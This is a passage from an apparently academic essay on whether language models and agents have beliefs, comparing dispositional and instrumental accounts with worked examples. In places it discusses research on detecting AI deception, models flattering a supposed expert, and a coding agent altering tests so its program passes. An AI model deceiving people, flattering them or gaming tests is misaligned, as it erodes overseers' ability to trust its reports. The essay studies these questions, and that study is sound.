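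Both results are dated and provide little evidence about current models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models are coherent enough for ascriptions of belief to predict their behaviour well, which was not generally true of early models. The contrast between Paris and cobalt still illustrates how the test works. The test applies to one proposition at a time, so there may be no single answer to whether a model has beliefs.

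Schwitzgebel expects robots to make this way of talking unavoidable. Suppose a robot that assists a nurse has a record of which drawer holds a patient's pills. If someone secretly moves the pills, the robot will go to the old drawer when they are due, find nothing, and ask whether anybody has taken them. People will naturally say that it thought the pills were there. He predicts that people will drop the asterisk because it can't be pronounced, and that the question of whether such robots "really" believe will come to seem like a philosopher's quibble. One reader of the blog post replied that this is a reason to be careful, because people who hear that a model believes things may start treating it as conscious.

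### A definition for agents

A researcher who wants a computer to check automatically whether one agent is deceiving another needs something more exact. Francis Ward and colleagues supplied a definition in 2023, and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, put it to work in simple games. An agent believes a proposition if:

1. it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and
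2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false.

In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) use the same definition in a risk-grading scheme for deception research, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. They chose this definition because it requires no claims about what goes on in an AI system's mind and because researchers can test it by changing what a system is told and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

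Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. One player, the signaller, is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. The signaller knows which it is, but the other player, the target, does not. The signaller either defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller scores 2 if the target leaves it alone, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

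Suppose the target attacks only when the signaller retreats. The signaller's scores are then:

| Signaller | Defends, so no attack | Retreats, so the target attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Weak | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Both types do better by defending, so the signaller always defends. The target learns nothing from seeing this, so the probability that it faces a strong opponent is still 0.9. Holding back earns the target 0.9 on average and attacking earns 0.1, so it holds back.

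In another case, the signaller is weak and the target holds back. The target would also have held back if it had observed that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. It meets both conditions for believing that the signaller is strong, so it has a false belief. The signaller has also deceived the target on purpose. If the target had been certain to hold back anyway, the signaller would have retreated and scored 3.

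The target's belief in this example is odd. The target should have a credence of 0.9, but under the definition this counts as a plain belief because the target acts as it would if it were certain. The result is worse with other stakes. Suppose the signaller still always defends, but a successful attack on a weak opponent is worth 20. Attacking now earns 2 on average, so the target attacks, as it would if it had observed weakness. By the definition, it believes that the signaller is weak, although it should think this only 10 per cent likely. Similarly, a woman who takes an umbrella because there is a one in five chance of rain would count as believing that it will rain.

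Starace and colleagues call this disposition "acceptance", meaning that an agent acts as though it were certain. That is a better name for it than "belief". A woman can accept that it will rain when she packs her bag and still bet against rain.

### Booking a trip

The definition can also be applied to an agent that books travel. A researcher would give it the same task several times and vary only what its tools tell it about the Eiffel Tower. A competent agent would probably behave like this:

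| Task | Told nothing about the tower | Told it is in Paris | Convinced it is in Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a trip to see the Eiffel Tower | Books Paris | Books Paris | Books Rome |
| Book a hotel for a conference in Paris | Books Paris | Books Paris | Books Paris |

In the first task, the agent that hears nothing acts as if it had observed that the tower is in Paris, and it would have acted differently if it had observed that the tower was elsewhere. It therefore believes that the tower is in Paris. In the second task, it books the same hotel wherever the tower is. Starace and colleagues call the agent's belief unidentifiable from its behaviour in such cases. The agent may still have a belief, but the belief has no bearing on this task, so the researcher should choose another.

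The signaller in the war game is a harder case. It sees its own strength directly but defends whether it is strong or weak, so its move gives no evidence of what it believes about its strength. It may still have a belief, just as a poker player who keeps a straight face still knows what cards she holds. Each of Sahbane and colleagues' games lasts a single round, so there are no other decisions to examine. An agent that works for hours makes many decisions, and a belief that doesn't affect one of them may affect another.

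Real agents are also harder to test because they may distrust the web page or message they are given, whereas players in the game can't doubt what they observe. An agent that is quite sure the Eiffel Tower is in Paris will treat a report that it is in Rome as a hoax and book a trip to Paris anyway. A careless researcher would record that the agent acts the same either way and conclude that no belief can be identified, when the belief was too firm for the test. An agent that follows whatever document it read last would pass the test easily. Schwitzgebel's fifth condition counts against that agent, because its tendencies change as soon as it reads an unconvincing story.

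### Beliefs and desires come together

The chatbot whose developer trained it to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome passed every test that relied on its answers. A test of its actions would be to give it a laptop and ask it to arrange a visit to the tower. If it says the tower is in Rome but books a trip to Paris, then under the act-as-if definition it believes the tower is in Paris, and its statements start to look like deception. If it books a trip to Rome, it believes what it says and is merely wrong.

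The same action can come from different beliefs, depending on what the agent wants. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* reviews an old objection to behaviourism, by the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, that no belief or desire leads to any particular behaviour by itself. A person who wants an ice cream will reach for one only if she knows that it is an ice cream and doesn't mind owing someone a favour. Similarly, an agent might book a trip to Rome because it thinks the Eiffel Tower is there and wants to help, or because it thinks the tower is in Paris but wants above all to seem consistent.

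Dispositionalists usually respond by defining belief and desire together. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Robert Stalnaker's 1984 version. Someone believes a proposition if they tend to act in ways that would generally get them what they want, provided that the proposition and their other beliefs are true. They desire an outcome if they tend to act in ways that would generally produce it, provided that their beliefs are true. The definitions are circular, but they can be tested as a pair because each combination of belief and desire fits only some behaviour. A researcher could, for example, give the agent a chance to correct the booking when nobody seems to be watching. No such test would expose an agent that pretended perfectly in every possible situation, and a strict dispositionalist has to say that this agent really believes the tower is in Rome.

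### Whether models act at all

All this assumes that a model has desires, or at least something it consistently tries to do. Goldstein and Levinstein treat this as the main open question about whether chatbots have minds. They are fairly confident that language models represent the world, but less sure that the models have stable dispositions to act, which nearly every theory of belief requires in some form.

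They don't think a model's confinement to text is a serious obstacle to its having beliefs, since a person who could act only by typing could still have them. Some of their evidence comes from economic games that Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had ChatGPT play in a 2024 study. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 tended to offer more as proposer if it had already played the responder. GPT-4's offers didn't change, but it tended to ask for less as responder after playing the proposer.

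Goldstein and Levinstein find this suggestive but not decisive, and even "suggestive" may be too strong. The first model may have learned how a low offer looks from the other side and come to believe that one would fail. But it is equally possible that talk of fair shares earlier in the conversation made a generous number more likely to come next. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change what the model had reason to expect from its opponent and see whether its offers changed accordingly.

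Agents provide much better evidence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss Smallville, a simulated town from 2023 whose inhabitants ran on GPT-3.5. Each had a written backstory and a file of memories, and used the language model to plan its day. One, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs on any viable dispositional account that doesn't require consciousness. They suggest that for an agent to believe something is for its memory file to contain a sentence to that effect. This account must be incomplete, since the agents also rely on many facts about parties that appear only in the model's weights.

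Coding agents now carry out much longer plans, breaking a task into parts, testing their work and trying again when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that it is natural to describe this behaviour using beliefs about the code, but they raise three doubts. The user sets the agent's goals, each session starts with no memory of the last, and the agent's behaviour results from a patchwork of training and instructions with no clear priority.

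The first two doubts seem weak. An employee who takes every goal from her manager still has beliefs about how to reach it, and designers can add memory, as they did with the files in Smallville. The third is more serious because it is related to instability, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider the greatest threat. If a small change in the wording of a prompt makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to see its actions as different means to one end.

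*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) adds to this worry. It tested how a long context changes both what models say and what they do. Debate and persuasion shifted GPT-5 a great deal, while Claude Sonnet 4 was more vulnerable to gradual change as it read and did research. Models often changed their stated view without fully acting on the new one, or changed their actions without revising what they said. People do this too, but a dispositional belief is supposed to be a pattern that includes both speech and action, and a model whose speech and action change separately fits that pattern badly.

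Goldstein and Levinstein offer two possible replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent, with its own beliefs and desires, whose behaviour is stable enough within that conversation. The second is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the variation, and the conflicting answers show that the model doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply needs independent support, because anyone could use it to explain away any inconsistency. The first is more plausible for agents working on one task, but it gives up the idea that a model has lasting beliefs, and it also has trouble with shifts in the middle of a long conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and call for more research on how stable models' strategies are when the prompt changes.

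### The lookup table

In his own objection, published in 1981, Block describes a machine with perfectly stable dispositions. A team of programmers lists every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

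Block's machine would respond sensibly to anything, but he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking in advance. He was writing about intelligence because he thought older objections had already defeated behavioural definitions of belief, but his machine would also have beliefs*. It would say that Paris is the capital of France, deny that Nice is, and help a tourist who wanted to avoid the capital.

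The machine could never exist, because by Block's estimate it would have to store around 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that this doesn't matter if the claim is about what intelligence *is*, because one possible counterexample refutes a definition. That seems right, but the size matters a lot to anyone who uses behaviour as evidence. A model with 405 billion parameters can't store that many conversations, so if it answers sensibly whatever people say to it, it must be doing something other than looking up the replies.

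A small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on written records of the board game Othello provides direct evidence of this. Every game begins with one of four moves, and the researchers excluded from training all games that began with one particular move. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the network did equally well on the excluded games, which would have had no entry in a table of the recorded games.

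Block also denies that he is prejudiced against minds unlike ours. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to process information quite differently, and he would call them intelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing the right behaviour, playing back somebody else's answers, doesn't count as intelligent. He compares it to how a man could play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other.

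McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes even this. He points out that nobody need write the answers. If scientists one day have a program that models a human mind, other software could automatically work out its responses in advance and store them in a table that gives the same replies. McDermott thinks we should credit this optimised version with whatever mental states we credited to the original. But Block could deny that the transformation preserves them, since working out every answer beforehand may just move the thinking to an earlier time, as filming a lecture does.

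A dispositionalist can also accept that the table has beliefs. Pelczar defends a view of this kind in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. He replaces the table with a vast set of spreadsheets that control a human body by radio. They match each pattern of sensory signals to a movement and to the number of the next sheet. On his view, what a system believes is determined by how its outputs depend on its inputs, whatever mechanism connects them. He acknowledges that this is a much lower standard for machine minds than most experts use.

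A less drastic option is to add a condition that excludes systems that play back stored conversations. Block would call this a surrender, since the account would then depend on what happens inside the system. But the surrender would be very small, because the condition excludes no system yet built that converses well at length, and it doesn't require a belief to have any particular internal form.

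### The demand for consciousness

Schwitzgebel's full account, as opposed to belief*, gives a different reason to doubt that the table believes anything, since presumably nothing would surprise it. The same reason applies to any AI system that isn't conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call accounts that require conscious dispositions "wide" and those that don't "narrow". On Schwitzgebel's wide account, a system with the right behaviour but no experiences is at best a borderline believer.

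Schwitzgebel includes feelings in his account of belief because we care about what goes on in people's heads as well as what they do. Someone might call plaid dungarees hideous and avoid them, yet secretly feel delight whenever she sees a pair. Most of us would hesitate to say that she believes they are hideous. This is a good argument that contrary feelings can undermine a belief. It is less clear that having no feelings would do the same, and Schwitzgebel expects people's intuitions to differ about that case.

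Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond that if an advanced alien species made contact with us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious. They add that few theories of belief have required a belief to be accompanied by a conscious state. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly allows that we may ascribe knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models if we understand those states in an undemanding way, but urges more caution about consciousness.

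The choice of version matters a lot because Schwitzgebel doesn't expect scientists to agree any time soon on which AI systems are conscious. On the wide account, we could know everything an agent would say or do and still not know whether it fully believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Paris. He prefers that account, but he has no strong objection to a purely behavioural one, since people often care much more about what a believer does than about its inner life. He suspects that requiring consciousness for belief may soon look old-fashioned.

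## The instrumental account: belief as what predicts behaviour

If a colleague at a party wants to catch the last train and believes that it leaves at ten, she will probably leave the party before then. People make predictions like this constantly. On the instrumental account, we are right to ascribe a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict what the system does. This was the third definition that the AI safety researchers compared in November 2024. It goes back at least to *Intentional Systems* (1971), which examines systems whose behaviour we can sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them.

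### Three ways to predict a system

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we find out what the thing is made of and apply the laws of physics, as a cook roughly does when he expects a forgotten pot to boil over. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will do what it was designed to do. For example, we can tell when an alarm clock will ring from its setting, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. This works only if the clock functions as designed. If it were full of liquid helium, we would have to return to the physical stance to predict its behaviour.

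The third strategy is the intentional stance, in which we treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. "Intentional" is used here in a technical sense to describe states that are about something, and it doesn't imply that the thing acts on purpose.

The table applies the three stances to an agent that runs on Llama 3.1 405B and has to book a trip to the Eiffel Tower.

| Stance | What we need to know | What we have to do |
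|---|---|---|
| Physical | The state of every chip and every signal that reaches it | Solve the physics of a data centre |
| Design | The weights, the surrounding program and the exact context | Carry out roughly 400 billion multiplications for each token |
| Intentional | The agent wants to book the trip and believes that the tower is in Paris | Infer that it will book travel to Paris |

The intentional stance takes far less work to apply than the other two, but it leaves out a lot of detail, such as the wording of the agent's confirmation message.

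### How a prediction works

Someone who takes the intentional stance works out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. They then predict that it will act to get what it wants, based on those beliefs.

Dennett's rule is to ascribe to a system, as beliefs, all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. If a man was awake and watching while someone loaded a gun, hardly anyone will accept that he didn't know it was loaded. He may well not know how many people in the room wore glasses, because he had no reason to care. A false belief needs a special explanation, which usually involves true beliefs. A woman may believe a false rumour because she correctly believes that Jones told her and that Jones is clever.

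A language model's experience, in this sense, is its training text and its context. Nearly all the text about the Eiffel Tower places it in Paris, and the location matters to an agent that has to book a visit, so by this rule we should ascribe to the model the belief that the tower is in Paris. To ascribe the belief that it is in Rome, we would need a further explanation, such as a developer having trained the model on false documents.

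We attribute desires in a similar way. People ought to want survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, so we assume they do unless we have reason to think otherwise. It is much less obvious what a language model ought to want.

We also have to assume some degree of rationality. Dennett starts from an ideal in which people believe everything that follows from their beliefs and never contradict themselves, then relaxes it where necessary. In practice we need to expect only that a system will draw the conclusions that matter to what it is doing, so this account is less demanding than belief+. If people contradict or deceive themselves badly enough, the method gives no clear answer, and Dennett holds that there is then no fact about exactly what they believe. The same might be true of the Qwen model that tended towards "no" both when Li and colleagues asked whether a label applied and when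 they asked whether it didn't.

Most of these predictions are imprecise. We can't predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but we may be quite sure that she will side with the unions against her party. In chess, we often can't use the intentional stance to predict the exact move, but we can use it to narrow dozens of legal moves to half a dozen reasonable ones.

### When a belief earns its place

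We can make almost anything look like a believer if we choose its beliefs to fit what we already know it does. Dennett gives the example of a lectern. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and then correctly predict that it won't move. But we already knew it wouldn't move, so ascribing the belief and desire gave us no new predictive power.

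Lederman and Mahowald compare explanations that cite beliefs and desires with rival explanations. Gravity explains an apple's fall at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground does, and would probably predict more accurately what the apple would do in other circumstances. Explaining why a woman buys a cup of coffee through the biology of her cells would be vastly more complicated than saying that she wants coffee, and the gain in accuracy wouldn't justify the added complexity.

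In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes this trade-off more exact with pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Describing such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few dots wrong, we can instead state the rule (ten black dots, then ten white, and so on) and list the exceptions. With nine wrong dots, the list would take about 90 bits, because ten bits are enough to identify any of the 900 positions. On Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has thought of it. We can shorten the description further by leaving out the exceptions and accepting some errors.

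Dennett then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which one simple rule determines whether each cell will be on or off next, depending on its eight neighbours. One could in principle build a chess computer out of these cells. An observer who knew only the rule could predict the computer's next move by calculating the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who realised it was playing chess could predict the move by looking for a good one. This is riskier, because the program may play badly, but it saves an enormous amount of work. Dennett thinks we save about as much in ordinary life. We can easily predict that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, but it would be hopeless to try by tracing the light to his eyes and the signals through his nerves.

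### How this differs from a disposition

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that this is close to the dispositional account, since both depend on what a system would do across many situations and neither requires a particular internal structure. But on the instrumental account a belief ascription must be weighed against other ways of predicting the same behaviour, whereas a disposition can count as a belief whatever else explains it.

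Under the act-as-if definition that Sahbane and colleagues used in their war game, a thermostat can believe that a room is cold. It turns on the boiler as though it had observed that the room was cold, and would have left it off if it had observed that the room was warm. The instrumental account also requires that attributing this belief to the thermostat predict something that "it turns on the boiler below 20 degrees" doesn't, and it seems not to.

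The comparison also helps with the woman who takes an umbrella because there is a one in five chance of rain. Under the act-as-if definition, she believes that it will rain, which would lead us to predict, wrongly, that she will accept an even bet on rain. If we instead ascribe to her a credence of 0.2, we can predict both that she will take the umbrella and that she will turn down the bet, so the credence is the better ascription.

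A similar comparison separates the bare model from the agent. If we say that a bare model believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, we will correctly predict how it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", but we will probably be wrong if those words end a story in which engineers have moved the tower to Rome. If we instead say that the model continues a text as its author would, we predict both completions correctly. This description requires us to consider what the author believes, but it doesn't ascribe any beliefs to the model. Ascribing the belief to the agent, however, helps us predict which airport and hotel it will choose, and that it will object when a traveller plans to see the tower while in Rome.

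The instrumental account explains how connecting a model to a booking site could seem to give it a belief about Paris. The connection adds a lot of behaviour that the belief helps to predict.

### What predictive success establishes

People who agree that it is useful to ascribe beliefs to chatbots can still disagree about whether chatbots have any. The weakest claim is only that ascribing beliefs is useful. Smith and colleagues imagine a programmer who realises that Gemini is getting confused because it thinks he is managing his Python software with virtualenv, when he is using Poetry. He adds this to the prompt. His diagnosis is useful whether or not Gemini really thinks anything. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a 1987 passage in which Dennett describes a view of this kind as an emerging consensus. On that view, strictly speaking, beliefs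 don't exist, but we can't manage in practice without talking about them.

Interpretationism makes the much stronger claim that having beliefs just is being well predicted as a rational believer. In *True Believers*, Dennett says that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense. Believing a particular proposition means that the most predictive interpretation of the system includes that belief. This view is hard to reconcile with the claim that beliefs don't strictly exist. In *Real Patterns*, he takes a middle position by comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. You can't find a chair's centre of gravity by cutting the chair open, but physicists have good reason to take such points seriously. He declines to say whether this makes him a realist.

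Two other philosophers, Donald Davidson and David Lewis, developed the idea by asking how someone could come to understand a stranger from scratch. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Davidson's view that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to them. The interpreter has to work out what the speaker believes and what his words mean together, because a man who points at a rabbit and says "hare" may be wrong about the animal or use the word differently.

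Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* describes the task as determining the beliefs and desires of Lewis's stranger, Karl, without direct access to facts about his mind or the meanings of his words. Lewis lets the interpreter use every physical fact about Karl, including facts about his brain. An interpreter of a language model who followed Lewis could therefore use probes as well as behaviour.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, keeps the interpretationist's definition but gives the result another name. A system has a quasi-belief in a proposition if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something that believes it, according to an appropriate scheme of interpretation. An interpretationist would call this a belief. Chalmers leaves open whether it is one, which allows him to say that chatbots have quasi-beliefs without taking a side. (He ascribes them to something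 like a conversation and not to the model itself.)

This lets researchers discuss whether a coding agent thinks it is writing for Windows or Linux without first settling what belief is. But the standard is easy to meet. Chalmers himself calls quasi-beliefs "cheap" and gives the example of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner whose map lets us interpret it as believing that a flat has a certain layout.

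Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds quasi-belief and quasi-desire too easy to attribute to be of much help. Even ELIZA could quasi-desire to know more about the person it was talking to, and he thinks a modern chatbot differs from ELIZA in more than degree. He also points out that a single prompt telling a model to play a villain can reverse its quasi-beliefs, so he thinks the term no longer describes a psychological state. He prefers to say that models predict and steer rather than believe and desire.

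The objection about ELIZA is less serious if we compare predictions, because we can predict what it will say next far better from its stock replies than from its supposed curiosity. The villain example is a bigger problem, because we can't use a belief that disappears after one prompt to predict what a model will do in other conversations. That belief may still help us predict a great deal within the conversation where it holds, and some of the beliefs we ascribe to a model may survive many changes of prompt.

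*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives another reason not to stop at quasi-belief. Developers train language models to reproduce the patterns of human conversation, so imitation can explain behaviour that we would otherwise attribute to a mental state. An injured animal doesn't raise this problem, because it didn't learn to behave as if in pain by copying other animals. The problem matters for deciding whether a quasi-belief is a real belief, but it is less damaging to the instrumental account, because the way a system acquired a pattern of behaviour doesn't determine how well a belief predicts it. Children also learn a great deal by imitation. Imitation becomes a real alternative to belief as an explanation when it would lead us to expect different behaviour, as it does for the bare model that continues a story about Rome.

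### Beliefs, desires and actions

Smith and colleagues use a pragmatic version of the account in their work on lie detectors, in which a system believes something insofar as treating it as if it believes that thing lets us predict what it will do. They choose this definition partly because it is more liberal than the representational account. They think an explicit internal representation of a proposition might be enough for belief, but don't think it is necessary.

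They describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us work out the third. They give the example of a dog near unattended food. If it wants the food and believes nobody is watching, the dog will probably eat it. If we know the dog wants the food but see it hold back, we can guess it thinks someone is watching. If it clearly knows nobody is watching and still holds back, perhaps it isn't hungry.

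We can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we have a good idea of what animals want: to feed, flee, fight and mate. Nobody has a comparable list for language models. Smith and colleagues compare the suggestion that a model wants to minimise its errors in predicting text, which is what pretraining rewards, to saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. Evolution does favour fitness, but animals don't think about it. So when a model does something, we know only its action and have to infer both its beliefs and its desires, and many combinations of the two will fit.

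In one example, researchers gave models a multiple-choice question about viruses in a prompt where the user said that the right answer would help him make a biological weapon and a wrong one would make his project fail. He told the model to reply with a single letter. If the model gives a wrong letter, it may not know the right answer. It may also know the answer and be trying to deceive him, or it may be trying to refuse, choosing a wrong letter as the closest thing to a refusal that his instructions allow.

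When Smith and colleagues tried this on Google's Gemma 3 27B, it often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. The explanation counts against ignorance. They think it also makes deception less likely, since a deceiver wouldn't confess immediately. But they admit that Gemma might have wanted to deceive and been unable to hold back the disclaimer. The wrong letter alone would have been very little evidence for or against either possibility.

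More observations can narrow the possible explanations of a behaviour. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining gets the door open. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it goes on whining in the same way, the second, simpler explanation is probably right. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a model by changing what its audience seems to know.

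This is harder with a model than with a dog, because a prompt meant to change only the situation may also change what the model believes or lead it to play a role.

### When speaking is the only action

The best evidence that a man is lying is that he acts against what he says. If he tells his wife that the safe is empty and then goes to it for money, we believe what he did over what he said. Smith and colleagues point out that an ordinary conversation with a chatbot has no equivalent of going to the safe. It is easy to get a chatbot to contradict itself, but both claims are statements, and it isn't clear why either should count as what the model really believes.

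On the instrumental account, attributing a belief to a chatbot is justified only if it helps predict something besides the sentence that expresses the belief. If the only thing to predict is which sentences the chatbot will produce, "it believes that the tower is in Rome" and "it will say that the tower is in Rome" make nearly the same predictions, and the second is simpler.

Some text does provide this kind of evidence. In Cooney and colleagues' model, the hidden assumption about the user's gender predicted how the model translated into French, although the translation wasn't a statement about the user. Similarly, someone could ask a chatbot to plan a day around the Eiffel Tower and see which metro line it recommends. Text seems to count as this kind of evidence when the model is doing something other than reporting its view on the question.

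Agents have many more opportunities to act against what they say, and Smith and colleagues suggest that studying them may be the solution. They warn that agents' behaviour in realistic settings also has more possible explanations. A coding agent that alters a test so its program passes may be trying to mislead its user, or training may have rewarded it for getting tests to pass by any means.

### Whether thermostats have beliefs

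We can predict what a thermostat will do by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes the room is too cold. If being predictable in this way is all it takes to have beliefs, the thermostat has them, and most people take that as a reason to reject the theory. DeVita makes the same objection about AI in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, arguing that interpretationism ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems.

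Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use a distinction from the philosopher William Child. Under pure interpretationism, a system has a belief if it can be interpreted as having it. Supplemented interpretationism adds a further condition. They attribute to Dennett the condition that ascribing beliefs must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. This excludes the thermostat (their own example is a thermometer), because an engineer who knows how it works gains nothing by ascribing beliefs to it.

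However, the condition seems to make belief depend on how much the observer knows. Someone who had never seen a thermostat might find it very useful to say that it believes the room is cold. Dennett rejects the idea that a thing could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. The dot pictures suggest a better way to state the condition, which is to compare the descriptions themselves, regardless of who is using them. The rule about 20 degrees is as short as the story about beliefs and just as accurate, even if an observer hasn't worked it out.

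Dennett prefers to accept that a thermostat has something like a belief and to explain why it amounts to so little. A thermostat has no concept of heat. If an engineer connected the same mechanism to different equipment, it could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its state is about temperature only because of what it is attached to.

Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also learns to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable supplier. With each addition, it could do fewer other jobs without internal reorganisation, and its states become more definitely about heat and this particular room. Dennett sees no point at which it suddenly becomes a real believer.

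The same reasoning suggests an answer to the English\* example. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a model's weights would also fit a community whose word "Paris" meant something else, but Dennett thinks that even a person's internal organisation would fit a sufficiently exact copy of the Earth. Her beliefs are about her own boiler rather than its duplicate because she lives with it, and an agent that books hotels in Paris is connected to the city in the same way.

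A capable agent also easily passes the test that the thermostat fails. No rule as short as "it turns on the boiler below 20 degrees" predicts what the agent will do when a flight is cancelled or when the user turns out to be afraid of lifts. The extra condition therefore answers only part of DeVita's objection, because it excludes simple machines but not the systems people disagree about.

### What has to be inside

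Interpretationism doesn't require a belief to take any particular form inside the system, which is why Block's lookup table also counts against its pure version. Dennett nevertheless thinks the account greatly restricts what a believer can be like inside. The number of situations a system might face grows explosively as its abilities increase, so a finite brain can cope only by representing the world very efficiently. He thinks a language of thought, in which the brain combines symbols as we combine words, is a reasonable guess about how it does this, but that is a separate hypothesis, which the success of the intentional stance doesn't prove.

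Smith and colleagues give an example of a behavioural pattern with no single cause. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent can exploit this habit, yet the program may contain nothing that represents a discovered attack, because the search arrives at each one separately. Smith and colleagues don't find this mechanism very plausible for language models, but the example shows that a useful prediction needn't correspond to anything a probe could find.

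On this account, researchers should study a model's behaviour first and then look for whatever inside the model produces it. Similarly, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that research on models' internals has to be grounded in behaviour. They think methods that match internal features to beliefs and desires are too fragile to tell us what we want to know.

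### When two interpretations predict equally well

Suppose a woman arrives at her office without her keycard and says she left it at home. Smith and colleagues ask whether she believes that the card is in the bedroom, on the bed, in her coat, or on some flat surface. Many of these beliefs would predict her behaviour at the office equally well, and the researchers suspect there may be no deeper fact about which one she holds. They conclude that there are limits to how precisely we can specify a belief, but that these limits don't make beliefs meaningless.

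This seems right, and not very worrying. We could find out more by watching where she looks first when she gets home. If no behaviour would distinguish two of the descriptions, it is hard to see why the choice between them would matter.

Dennett adds that language makes beliefs and desires look more exact than they are. In his joke, a customer asks for some baked beans and the waiter asks how many. The customer had no number in mind but could easily be pushed into giving one. People are especially tempted to treat a chatbot's sentence as a precise record of a belief, because chatbots answer every question in definite sentences.

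Disagreements about what someone will do are more serious. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who ascribe somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Suppose each predicts her behaviour correctly 90 per cent of the time, but they make different mistakes. They may even disagree about whether she will kill herself. Whoever is wrong can reasonably treat the mistake as one of the errors he expected, just as he would if he were wrong about her ordering the lobster. If neither can improve his method by learning from the other's successes, Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

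Davidson thought such differences were harmless, like giving the same temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett replies that Brown and Jones make conflicting predictions, which a difference in temperature scale never produces.

Language models may be more exposed to this problem than Ella is. The models described earlier switched to a wrong answer when a user with a supposed doctorate preferred it. They may have still believed the right answer and wanted to please the user, or they may have wanted to be accurate and sincerely deferred to an expert. Both interpretations predict the switch, but they differ on what a model would do if it later had to rely on the answer, for instance in a program it was writing. Researchers often don't collect that evidence.

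Some philosophers add a rule for choosing between interpretations, and Williams describes two in *Mindreading Simulation and Interpretation*. One favours the interpretation that makes more of the subject's beliefs true. The other, which Williams has defended, favours the interpretation that makes the subject as justified, moral and prudent as possible. In the doctorate example, the first rule would suggest that the model kept its correct belief and flattered the user. The second might suggest that it sincerely deferred, since there is nothing wrong with listening to an expert. The second rule would be risky for anyone trying to detect deception, because it favours innocent explanations of the suspected system's behaviour.

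### Whether usefulness is a fact about the system

Critics of the instrumental account object that the usefulness of a belief ascription depends on our purposes, so it is a fact about us rather than about the model. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a post on an online forum, makes this argument about preferences. It holds that an agent's preferences are part of an interpretation we choose for some purpose, rather than facts about the world. They feel like facts because people instinctively interpret each other in the same way.

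Dennett replies that we are free to choose the stance, but whether it predicts behaviour successfully is an objective matter. People can also choose to predict each other's lives from the stars, but those predictions fail. In *Real Patterns*, he adds that nobody has become rich by betting on astrological patterns.

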